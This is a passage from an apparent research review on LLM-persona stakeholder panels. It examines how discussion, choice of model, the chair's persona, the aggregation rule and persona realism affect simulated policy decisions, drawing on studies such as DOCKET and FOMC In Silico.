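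Discussion did not always reduce overall disagreement. The typical distance between a persona's weights and the group average dropped from 0.061 to 0.035 when the prompt had no clinic description, but it roughly doubled, from 0.022 to about 0.044, when the clinic faced heavy overtime. Part of that rise may be noise, because the starting weights average up to 20 answers and each later score is a single whole number. Still, the personas were at least as far apart as before, and their differences no longer followed their roles. An organiser who measured only agreement would have concluded that this panel had kept its diversity, so organisers need to measure role loyalty separately.

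Discussion also changed the decision. Before it, the average weights selected appointment schedules with 72 or 86 minutes of total patient waiting and no overtime. Afterwards, they selected schedules with 23 or 50 minutes of waiting and up to 16 minutes of overtime. The selected schedule changed in all four versions after either kind of exchange, and in none after averaging. So the personas moved together towards shorter waits instead of settling on their own average. A preference for shorter waits may or may not be the model's default.

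The clinic's situation also seemed to have little influence on the personas during discussion. Showing longer waits in the prompt raised the average rating for waiting by 0.59 points when the personas answered in private, but by only 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. In the later rounds, 96% of valid replies cited another persona's argument, but only 9% of replies in the long-wait version listed the average wait among the facts used.

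### One model or several

If a shared model causes artificial consensus, giving each seat a different model should help. Sela (2026) tested this in *Preserving Disagreement* with a system called the AI Council. Three advocates each argue for one policy option, criticise the other two and defend their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options. Each evaluator has an assigned value, such as security, practicality or simplicity, and none sees another's ranking.

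Sela ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on housing. For each question, one small model (Mistral-7B) played everyone in 25 runs, and seven different small models played the evaluators in the other 35. The main measure was first-choice concentration:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{v_{\max} - 7/3}{7 - 7/3}$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option. Seven votes give 100%, and three, the lowest possible number, give 14.3%.

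| Policy question | One model | Seven models | Seven models, weighted by coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

The leading option's average support fell sharply, from 5.6 to 4.5 of seven votes on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. But less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better representation, since seven evaluators voting at random would average about 29%, more than the mixed housing panels did. The evaluators weren't voting at random (the one assigned to performance chose deregulation in 74% of housing runs), but the measure alone doesn't separate principled disagreement from noise.

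Changing the models also changed more than their diversity, because each evaluator kept its own model in every run. The evaluators therefore differed in ability and political leaning as well as in role. Three of them were assigned the same value, security, so the differences in their behavior came from the models. One consistently backed established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance.

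The housing votes suggest the same problem. When Mistral-7B played every stakeholder, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. In the mixed panels, Mistral-7B played only the pragmatist and chose public housing 91% of the time. That choice may reflect the pragmatist's values, or Mistral-7B may tend to choose public housing whatever role it plays. With seven models, rent control won 15 runs and public housing 12, so the panel's most common recommendation changed even though its assigned values stayed the same.

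If one model always plays industry and another always plays the NGO, replacing one stakeholder with the other also replaces the model, which seriously confounds a test of panel composition. Rotating the models so that each one plays every role would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the model. Sela recognises this but did not rotate them.

Sela also tried to give more influence to evaluators who reasoned from their assigned values. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning but not its ranking, and scored from 0 to 1 how coherent the reasoning was with the assigned value. An evaluator's first choice normally earned two points and its second choice one. The weighting multiplied these points by the coherence score.

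On child welfare, the least coherent evaluators mostly agreed with the majority, so reducing their influence lowered concentration. On housing, the two most coherent perspectives both favoured deregulation, so giving them more weight raised concentration. Coherence does not guarantee diversity, because two evaluators can each be faithful to their values and still want the same policy. The model that writes best may also receive higher coherence scores, which would give a stakeholder more influence because of the model simulating it.

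The AI Council largely avoids discussion among its evaluators. In an earlier design, Sela showed the evaluators everyone's criticisms, and they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even one relevant counter-argument unsettled their votes. When Sela asked them to reread only their own reasoning, they changed no votes in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either hold their position or give it up entirely, with little in between.

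Sela also attributes the remaining agreement on child welfare to the debate, because rewriting the options to sound more balanced left concentration at 48.6%. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the evaluators never ranked the options without reading a debate. They may have preferred the option that offered families the most help anyway.

Evidence from other mixed groups is also modest. Wan and colleagues found that groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts after three rounds on news questions, compared with 36% for groups of GPT models. But groups made up only of Gemini kept 65%, those of Qwen 72% and those of GPT-4.1 32%. The mixed result is close to the average of those three, so the gain may come more from better members than from diversity. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, measured how far apart five agents' survey answers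 were before they talked. Mixing model families raised the average distance from about 6.5 to 9.5. Giving agents personas based on real survey answers raised it to 27.7 in a smaller pilot, well above the 18.8 found among human participants. Personas can therefore separate members far more than model diversity does at the start of a discussion.

### How drift varies between models

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the previous statements, wrote its own, and then answered six survey questions. The researchers combined the answers into an opinion score from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour).

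In one set of runs, five personas were strongly in favour and five strongly against. They included a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity and the head of a taxpayers' union. The researchers also ran a control in which the agents answered the survey 20 times without writing or reading any statements. The table shows the final spread of opinions (standard deviation) with and without discussion.

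| Model playing all ten agents | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side when there was no discussion. After discussion, the results ranged from two stable camps to almost no difference between the sides. Agents running on GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five, kept to their roles better than those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so using a newer model doesn't solve the problem. Swapping the same members could easily change the outcome on a GPT-4.1 panel and leave it unchanged on a Claude Opus 5 panel. Each figure comes from only three to five runs, but the gap between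 those two models is very large.

The control matters because some drift happens without discussion. Claude Opus 5 agents moved by an average of 0.51 during discussion and 0.26 without it. With milder personas, the spread of the same model's opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it. An organiser who ran only the discussion would have wrongly attributed that fall to it. For Claude Sonnet 5, discussion kept the milder personas further apart than repeated surveys did.

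Discussion can also exaggerate roles. The average opinion of GPT-4.1's pro-subsidy camp moved from 0.67 to 0.91. In another condition, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the milder personas group labels and told them their group's position, with more weight on their own group. All six models tested this way ended with a wider spread of opinions than in ordinary discussion. A stakeholder panel, whose members have labels such as "industry" and "NGO", might therefore drift less than a group of individuals, or polarise more than the real groups would.

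Models don't always change their positions in discussion. In Qian's (2026) *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, groups of two or three recent models debated 50 political and social questions without assigned roles. In every configuration, members ended with the answer they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. If models simply deferred to whoever spoke last, they should have changed their answers here too. A likely explanation for the difference is that these members started from their own defaults, while the personas in the subsidy discussions were defending assigned positions and could drift back to the model's defaults.

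Qian also found that the tone of a debate is a poor guide to whether anyone has changed position. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile, but their answers to the original questions barely moved in either case. Polite agreement in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of convergence, and an organiser should ask each persona for its position directly, before and after the discussion. Asking beforehand can also catch roles that never worked. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), two of six model families failed to play an adversary, and the supposed adversary agreed with everyone from the start.

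### Reminding a persona of its role

Personas can drift even when no one argues with them. Leins and colleagues simulated students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After every four turns, four model judges rated the student's latest replies on an 18-item symptom scale, scored from 0 to 54.

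With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the students hardly showed the symptoms in their role description. Some of the fall could reflect the conversation moving on to other topics, but reminders slowed it. Repeating the full role description cut the later rate of decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22% to 27%. The best method used a separate model to compare recent replies with the intended behaviour and write a specific correction. It cut the decline by 87%, but the final score was still only 18.9.

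A panel organiser could easily copy the full role description into every round. Specific corrections are more troublesome because a monitor that keeps returning the NGO persona to its original weights would preserve the effect of composition by preventing discussion from changing them. The discussion would then add nothing to the private ratings.

### When convergence is legitimate

Real stakeholders are supposed to influence each other. A union may learn that slow grid expansion threatens its members' jobs, and an industry association may learn that a cheaper route will end up in court. Ministries convene panels partly to encourage this. A simulated panel whose members never changed their positions would be a poor model of deliberation, so a composition effect that shrinks after a good exchange of reasons may be a correct result.

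People's views move slightly closer together during discussion. In the 12 citizens' assemblies that Flechtner uses for comparison, the average distance between participants' answers fell from 18.8 to 17.6. Role-playing models tend to converge more. *DEBATE* (2025), which recorded discussions among 2,788 people in groups of four, found that models agreed with one another more quickly and more strongly than people did. Training the models on human discussions brought them closer to the human pattern. But slower agreement does not guarantee better reasoning. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025), mixing assertive and empathetic personas made four of six small models take longer to agree on how to label tutoring transcripts, with no reliable gain in accuracy.

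The kind of change matters as well as its size. A union can accept a plan without deciding that wages matter less, so compromise should change the choice of plan more than the criterion weights. New information can reasonably change the weights too. But half the role differences reversed when the clinic personas exchanged only scores, which is hard to see as persuasion because they learned nothing except each other's numbers.

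A better test of compromise is whether the members' reasons still appear in the final answers. Wan and colleagues tracked the facts each agent brought to a discussion and counted how many remained in anyone's final answer. On news questions, groups of GPT-4.1 agents that all heard each other lost 68% of the important facts over three rounds, compared with 19% when the agents wrote three rounds without interacting. Instructing agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but preserved few facts. If a panel agrees on a grid route but its final answers no longer mention why the NGO objected to it, the agreement probably isn't a compromise.

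Flechtner uses a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index, that compares reasons with conclusions. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants i and j, the index compares how similar their ratings C are with how similar their rankings P are:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

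Here n is the number of pairs and ρ is a rank correlation. Suppose two members' ratings correlate at 0.6 but their rankings correlate at −0.2. The gap is 0.8, which gives that pair an index of −0.6. If discussion helps them see that their shared concerns point to similar policies, and the correlation between their rankings rises to 0.5, the index becomes 0.8. A pair that disagrees as much in its ratings as in its rankings scores the maximum of 1, because the members' reasons account for their disagreement. Ten identical copies would also score 1, so the index is only useful alongside a check that the members started out different.

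The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies but showed no clear change in Flechtner's pilot of 60 deliberations between personas on three topics. People's policy rankings had converged more than their ratings of the statements. The personas came to agree more on the statements, but their rankings barely changed, so discussion does not always erase the differences that matter for a decision. The pilot used only two models and is too small to show when those differences persist.

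Where the personas converge is another clue to whether their agreement comes from the members' interests or from the model. If panels with different members reach different compromises, and those compromises lean towards the groups with more seats, the discussion is passing on the members' interests. If every panel reaches the same compromise, but panels run on another model reach a different one, the agreement comes from the model.

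The format of the discussion can also produce agreement. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), stakeholder agents reached full consensus in 6% of debates when they argued for three rounds over a fixed list of actions, and in about 95% when they voted instead on a synthesis that incorporated their requested changes.

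## The chair and the decision rule

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which language models argue with each other, reports that 39.1% of those systems leave the final decision to a single agent, such as a judge or moderator. On a ten-member panel built that way, nine members only advise the chair, who makes the decision. Replacing an adviser is therefore a much weaker test of whether the panel's make-up changes the decision than replacing the chair.

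### A surgical department with one decision-maker

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how much the final decision-maker can change a group's decision when the evidence stays the same. The study simulated a spine surgery department and gave it 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck presses on the spinal cord. Guidelines accept either surgery or supervised rehabilitation for mild cases, which leaves room for judgement.

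The department has seven roles. A resident and a radiologist report the case, and a neurologist, an anaesthetist and a rehabilitation physician assess the risks. The researchers generated these statements once per case and replayed them word for word in every run. The deputy then offers options and objections, the rehabilitation physician replies, and the chair decides whether to operate now, order more tests first, choose conservative care or postpone. If the chair is undecided, it can ask for one more round.

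Only the chair's and deputy's prompts varied. The neutral chair had no instructions on how to run the meeting. The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and reject objections, while the avoidant chair had to magnify risks and shift the decision to the family. The consultative chair had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions and revise its plan where an objection had merit. The deputy's prompt described the chair and how the deputy should behave in front of it. Each version ran three times per case.

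| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned, now or later | Surgery judged to be indicated | Tests ordered per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 100% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 90% | 4.0 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 98% | 0.7 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 53% | 5.1 |

The autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery in all 13 cases where it could rise, and the avoidant persona lowered it in all 17 where it could fall. Both effects held with a different model and with reworded prompts, although those checks covered ten cases with one run each.

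The choice of chair mostly affected when the patient would have surgery. Even the avoidant chair planned an operation in 88% of runs, usually after more tests. But the neutral chair planned surgery in every run, so the autocratic chair could not have raised that rate. The avoidant chair also judged surgery to be indicated much less often, so it differed in its assessment of the patients as well as in timing.

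### Traits without instructions

These prompts partly dictated the result. The autocratic chair's prompt included a sample reply to objections: the compression is unambiguous and conservative treatment would waste time. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of prompts that described only character. The autocratic chair's self-esteem depends on being right, and the avoidant chair thinks first about who will get the blame. They barred words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "wait" from this second set.

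Without explicit rules about treatment, the autocratic chair operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, compared with 57% for the neutral chair. These shifts from the neutral chair are 57% and 76% as large, respectively, as the ones the explicit rules produced, so much of the effect doesn't depend on instructions about treatment.

Other behaviour largely disappeared once the explicit instructions were removed. The avoidant chair involved the family in 7.5% of runs, down from 78%. The autocratic chair left no more warning signs unaddressed than the neutral chair did, and all its plans had a fallback, compared with 40% under the explicit rules. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage such bad practice, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the trait prompts never mentioned these actions, and this fits what Wang and colleagues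 found in their games.

### Agreement that comes from leaning one way

Some developers of clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability. By that standard, the two extreme chairs look much better than the neutral one:

| Chair | All three runs agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
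| Autocratic | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The chance column shows why the extreme personas shouldn't be credited with making the decisions more consistent. The autocratic chair chose to operate at once in 56 of its 60 runs. A chair that ignored the patients and chose at random, but operated equally often, would choose to operate in all three runs of a case about 81% of the time, or (56/60)³. The autocratic chair's agreement was only 4 points above its chance rate, whereas the neutral chair's was 25 points above its own. Neither extreme persona raised Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With 20 cases, the estimates are too rough to show that kappa fell.

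A chair that decides consistently can still overlook something important, as in the case of a 75-year-old man with worsening balance, pressure on the spinal cord and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The neutral chair chose surgery, conservative care and more tests once each. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation three times and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The man's real doctors performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse, and a year later they had to put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

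A stakeholder panel that picks the same pathway in nine runs out of ten could be equally misleading. From repeated runs alone, its organiser can't tell whether the panel responds to the options or would favour the same kind of option whatever the question. The correction doesn't help here because it compares different cases, and the panel has only one policy question.

### From a chair's style to a chair's affiliation

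In other panels too, nobody averages the chair's view with anyone else's, so any change its prompt makes to that view can directly change the decision. In the invented grid example, replacing one of the ten panel members, an industry representative, with an NGO representative moves the gap between plans A and B by 0.23 points. If that member is the chair and decides alone by its own weights, the same swap moves the gap by 2.3 points and changes the choice from A to B, even though the other nine members stay the same.

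The size and direction of the surgical effects don't apply to a stakeholder panel. Bai and colleagues varied only the chair's style. An autocratic or avoidant style affects how soon a chair commits to a decision, while an affiliation affects which outcome it favours. They cite Stifini and colleagues (2026), who found that specialist roles changed the language GPT-5 used in a simulated tumour board but not its decisions. An "environmental NGO" label might likewise change the chair's vocabulary and little else. The consultative persona also had no clear effect on the rate of surgery, so even a persona given to the chair may not change the decision.

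The deputy also behaved differently with the autocratic chair. It was prompted to offer one option and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 per run to 1.0. The measured effects therefore come from the chair and deputy together.

A chair's style could still distort a test of its affiliation. In surgery, operating later is a different decision from not operating, but routes to net zero differ largely in their timing. The pathway that Ross and Ross's panel chose tightens climate policy only around 2045. A cautious chair might favour a late pathway whichever group it represents. If an organiser writes the industry chair as decisive and the NGO chair as careful, swapping one for the other changes both the chair's temperament and the interest it represents.

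A chair can also influence a discussion without having the last word. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two deliberately contrarian agents debate 100 topics. The agents' final positions were more alike when a "consensus builder" replaced the neutral moderator. Reza measured how similar the final statements were in meaning, so the result can't show which agent conceded.

### When the members can outvote the chair

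A vote can reverse the balance of power between the chair and the other seats. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulated the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, using 12 personas, each based on a real policymaker's biography and speeches. After two rounds of discussion, the chair proposes a rate, may revise it if enough members are uncomfortable with it, and then puts it to a vote.

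When a president's demand for a particular rate reached only the chair, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision did not change. A public demand shifted the members' preferred rates by about a tenth of what the president asked for, and no voting rule could filter out that shift. Changing the membership had a much larger effect. In a scenario of high inflation and a weak economy, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the 12 members with historical hawks, policymakers who favour higher rates to control inflation. This moved the year-end rate by 1.68 percentage points, much more than a change of chair did.

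This is strong evidence that membership can change a simulated panel's policy decision, but the conditions favoured finding an effect. The swap changed a third of the seats, interest rates can move in small steps, and hawks should stand out most when inflation is high. The model can also draw on a great deal of information about individual central bankers, whereas an invented spokesperson for an environmental group has no voting record.

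The Fed's real committee also votes, but its chair seems to dominate. Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, coded several decades of the committee's meeting transcripts. Decisions moved almost one for one with the chair's preferred change, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. Members who dissented had less influence on later decisions. Part of the chair's apparent power may come from proposing only what the committee will accept. Even so, a formal vote is a poor guide to each member's influence.

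### Guarding against the worst plausible weights

Where a formula makes the choice, its designer decides how disagreement counts. Averaging the members' weights treats the average as if everyone held it. Boresta and colleagues compared this with a robust rule, which first finds the plausible weights that make each option look worst and then picks the option whose worst result is least bad:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{w \in U}\ \sum_{c} w_c\, f_c(x)$$

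Here $f_c(x)$ is the burden that option x creates on criterion c, so lower is better, and U is the set of plausible weights. For the outpatient clinic, U contained every combination of three weights that summed to one, with each weight between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those the personas had given that criterion.

The clinic had to fit seven patients into a 300-minute session. Of 120 possible schedules, only five distinct combinations of waiting, idle time and overtime were undominated. The two rules disagreed about two of them when the weights came from personas that had seen heavy overtime and exchanged arguments:

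| Schedule | Patient waiting | Provider idle time | Overtime | Burden at mean weights | Worst-case burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer waits | 50 min | 15 min | 6 min | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| Shorter waits | 23 min | 25 min | 16 min | 0.263 | 0.283 |

The mean weights were 0.405 for waiting, 0.178 for idle time and 0.418 for overtime. With these weights, the first schedule ranks higher, although it has 27 more minutes of waiting than the second, because it has 10 fewer minutes each of idle time and overtime. The robust rule selects the second schedule because its worst case is milder, even though it has more overtime, the criterion with the largest mean weight. The first schedule does worst when waiting has its highest plausible weight, 0.554, and the second does worst when idle time has its highest, 0.267.

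The decision was close. Boresta and colleagues divide waiting by 120 minutes and the other two criteria by 60 to make them comparable. On those scales, the schedules tie when waiting has a weight of about 0.43. The mean weight was just below that, and the plausible range, 0.316 to 0.554, extends well to either side. The decision depends on the scales as much as on the weights. If the researchers had divided waiting by 60 as well, the schedules would have tied at a weight of about 0.27, and using the mean weights would also have led to the schedule with shorter waits. The personas never saw these scales when they rated the criteria.

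The two rules chose differently in 10 of 16 scheduling comparisons. In all ten, the robust rule chose a schedule with shorter waits, because schedules with little or no overtime put nearly all the burden on patients and so do badly in the worst case. In the emergency department, where the weights came from choices between options, the rules differed in five of six comparisons, and the robust rule always chose slightly longer waits and fewer staffed hours. For the larger model's patient persona, it saved 18 opening hours a week and added about one minute to the average wait.

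The five-of-six figure uses the average of simulated re-estimates of each persona's weight as its baseline. Against the weight estimated directly from the persona's choices, the robust rule differed in only three of six comparisons, all with the smaller model, whose choices mostly followed the order of the options. A robust rule can make panel membership irrelevant when personas are this noisy. The smaller model's patient and physician personas each had plausible weights covering the whole range from 0 to 1, so the weights didn't distinguish them and the rule picked the same option for both.

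With clearer personas, choosing the plan with the higher worst score can make a single seat decisive. Suppose the grid panel's plausible weights cover everything between its members' positions. On any panel with both sides present, plan A's worst score is 3.0, under the NGO's weights, and plan B's is 3.2, under industry's. B therefore wins with only one NGO and nine industry members, whereas under averaging it needs five NGO seats. If both personas drift halfway to the model default, the worst scores become about 3.5 for A and 3.3 for B, so A wins even with nine NGOs and one industry member.

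### Leaving the rule to the model

An organiser who doesn't specify a rule leaves the model to pick one. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that left the less satisfied person best off. The models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time when no rule was specified. When they were told that the users wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models set out the alternatives and asked the users, and almost never recommended a single option.

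When users let the model choose the rule, the three models reached different results from the same ratings. On real film ratings, Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the option with the highest total in 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 58% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 41%. All three applied either rule without error when told which to use, so ability doesn't explain the difference. In a separate check with no rule specified, repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8% to 20% of cases.

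The last step of Ross and Ross's workshop has no rule for when the final choice may depart from the ranking. If an NGO replaced industry and the pathway changed, the cause might be the NGO's weights, or the model might have switched from maximising the total to protecting the least satisfied member. A report on panel composition therefore has to state who makes the final choice and by what rule, and include the prompt for any seat that can overrule the others.

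## Whether the personas resemble the groups they are named after

A ministry can learn from swapping an industry persona for an NGO persona only if real industry associations and NGOs differ in roughly the way the personas do. This is true even if the chair and the decision rule stay the same.

Errors that the personas share matter less than errors in the difference between the groups. If both personas put 0.1 too much weight on cost, the swap still moves the panel's average weights by about the right amount, though from the wrong starting point. But in the invented grid example, halving the NGO's preference for plan B raised the number of NGO seats that B needed from five to seven. A persona could therefore favor the same plan as the real NGO and still give the ministry the wrong answer.

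### What real groups argue about

Before a US federal agency finalises a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites public comments and answers the significant ones. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments that people and organisations sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to break the comments into 13.6 million claims, sort the commenters into seven groups and label the main concern behind each claim.

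| Group | Economic | Environmental | Safety | Health | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Labour unions | 30% | 1% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| Advocacy groups | 10% | 44% | 2% | 11% | 9% |
| Government bodies | 19% | 23% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Expert organisations | 25% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 7% |
| Law firms | 13% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 67% |
| Individuals | 7% | 35% | 1% | 20% | 5% |

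These differences are large. If we treat the shares as criterion weights and compare only industry, unions and advocacy groups, role differentiation is 0.43 for industry on economic concerns, 0.42 for advocacy groups on the environment and 0.37 for unions on safety. In Boresta and colleagues' experiment, role differentiation for the clinic personas was between 0.02 and 0.14 before the personas talked.

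The comparison is loose, because the share of a group's arguments that concern an issue doesn't show how much weight the group gives that issue. A union may care about wages as much as safety but write mostly about safety because nobody else will. Industry has good reason to write about costs, since agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Groups also comment on different rules, and unions are especially active on aviation and workplace safety. When groups comment on the same rule, their concerns still differ, but the difference on the researchers' measure is less than half as large as it is across rules. Even so, a simulated panel whose industry and union members gave almost the same weights would be hard to reconcile with these comments.

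### Seven personas and 558 proposed rules

Spangher and colleagues turned part of the collection into a test of whether models can predict what people will say. It covers 43,371 distinct human claims and 558 dockets, the files that hold a proposed rule and the comments on it. A model reads the proposal's provisions and writes the claims it predicts the public will submit.

In the persona version, the model does this seven times, once for each group in the table, and the researchers pool the results. GPT-4o mini then compares each claim with up to three of the most similar human claims on the same docket and decides whether they make the same point. The table shows results without and with personas.

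| Model | Claims written per docket | Human claims the model also made | Model claims a human also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 → 99 | 27% → 54% | 20.5% → 21.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47 → 151 | 40% → 59% | 19.6% → 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 52 → 166 | 38% → 60% | 18.1% → 20.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 → 30 | 33% → 46% | 30.3% → 32.5% |

Personas raised the share of human claims that the models recovered by 12 to 27 points. But the three OpenAI models also wrote more than three times as many claims with personas, and a longer list of claims will match more human ones. The share of model claims that a human had also made rose by at most 2.2 points.

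Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this explanation, because it recovered 12 points more of the human claims while writing about 45% fewer claims of its own. The roles do seem to have broadened its range of arguments. Pooling seven passes of the plain prompt would have shown how much of the other models' gain came from the roles rather than from asking seven times.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether each persona argues like the group it is named after, which pooled results can't show. For the human claims each persona matched, they compared how often the claims came from a given group with the rate expected by chance. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The ratios were 1.04 to 1.15 for a persona's own group and 1.03 to 1.07 for the other groups. So when the union persona made a point that a real commenter had also made, that commenter was barely more likely than chance to be a union.

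This happened even though the prompts named each group's interests. The union prompt mentions worker safety, job protection and fair labour standards, and the advocacy prompt mentions environmental protection and equity. In the clinic experiment, hints like these were enough to produce the expected weights on three criteria. But a federal rule can have dozens of provisions, and knowing that unions care about safety isn't enough for the model to work out which ones a union will object to, or why.

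Giving the model facts improved accuracy more than giving it a role did. When GPT-5 could draw on evidence and statutes from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that a human had also made rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. But the share of human claims it covered fell from 38% to 29%, so this isn't a complete fix either.

Each persona had a short description and one pass per docket. Spangher and colleagues say that more elaborate prompting might do better, but a planner would probably use short role descriptions too.

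### Which side the models take

The personas had much more effect on which side the models took. To measure this, the researchers looked only at pairs of model and human claims about the same thing, and counted how often the two claims agreed rather than conflicted. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when it played a government body and 51% when it played an individual citizen.

Replacing the government persona with the citizen persona could easily make the panel less friendly to unions. But the personas would still be taking sides on much the same points, without raising the ones that the real groups raise.

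The next table shows agreement by group when the models had no persona.

| Who is commenting | Government claims | Industry claims | Advocacy claims | Labour claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 56% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 55% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 62% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 46% | 53% |
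| Human commenters | too few pairs | 77% | 71% | too few pairs | 75% |

All five models agreed most with government or industry, and four of them agreed least with labour. With personas, labour was last or tied for last in all five. Those figures pool the seven personas, so they show that the set as a whole leans away from unions, but not whether the union persona does.

This may not be a bias against unions, because other commenters may not agree with unions much either. The direct human comparison has only six labour pairs, with 67% agreement. For a second comparison, Spangher and colleagues took human claims about other rules from the same agency. These claims agreed with labour claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time.

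The main text of *DOCKET* concludes that models side with labour even less than people do, while its appendix concludes that they are no more opposed to labour than other commenters are. The appendix is more convincing, because the main text has no adequate human baseline for labour. The models are better described as taking roughly the median commenter's side. If that is their default, a panel persona whose group holds unusual views has to move further from it, and drift back towards the default will misrepresent that group the most.

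The exact percentages deserve some caution because they cover only the 21% to 33% of model claims that could be paired with a human claim. Other judge models also confirmed only 18% to 33% of the pairs that GPT-4o mini had labelled as opposing, and relabelled most of the rest as related. However, two other judges also found low agreement with labour.

A clearer difference is how rarely a model says no. Without a persona, GPT-5 mini opposed the proposal in 5.1% of its claims, while people did so in 30.4% of theirs. It suggested modifications in 86% of its claims, compared with 44% for people. Some of this may come from the prompt, which asks for concrete points about particular provisions and so invites amendments. The kinds of argument differed too:

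| Kind of argument | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Based on values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Based on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If personas carry this habit into a panel, almost any plan will look negotiable. An NGO persona that always asks for a modification will never use a veto, even when the decision rule gives it one. A planner could then conclude that a grid route is acceptable to everyone, even though the real NGO would go to court.

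### Simulated citizens and a real deliberative poll

The comments show what groups said but not how they would have voted after a discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with both ordinary surveys and a real deliberative event. Its personas are citizens rather than organisations, so the results apply only partly to stakeholder panels.

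The researchers began with 640 Korean personas, each described by age, sex, education, region and a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys, such as whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real people choosing it by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on which of six models was used.

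When panel members are swapped, it matters more whether the models get the differences between groups right. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of demographic groups. GPT-6 Sol, their main model, matched the direction of the human difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. One question asked whether stricter penalties or voluntary efforts should come first in solving environmental problems. Among the personas, 32% of those aged 60 and over chose penalties, compared with 39% of those aged 19 to 29. Among real Koreans, the older group chose penalties more often, by 53% to 49%. On that question, replacing a young persona with an old one would move the panel away from penalties, when it should move towards them.

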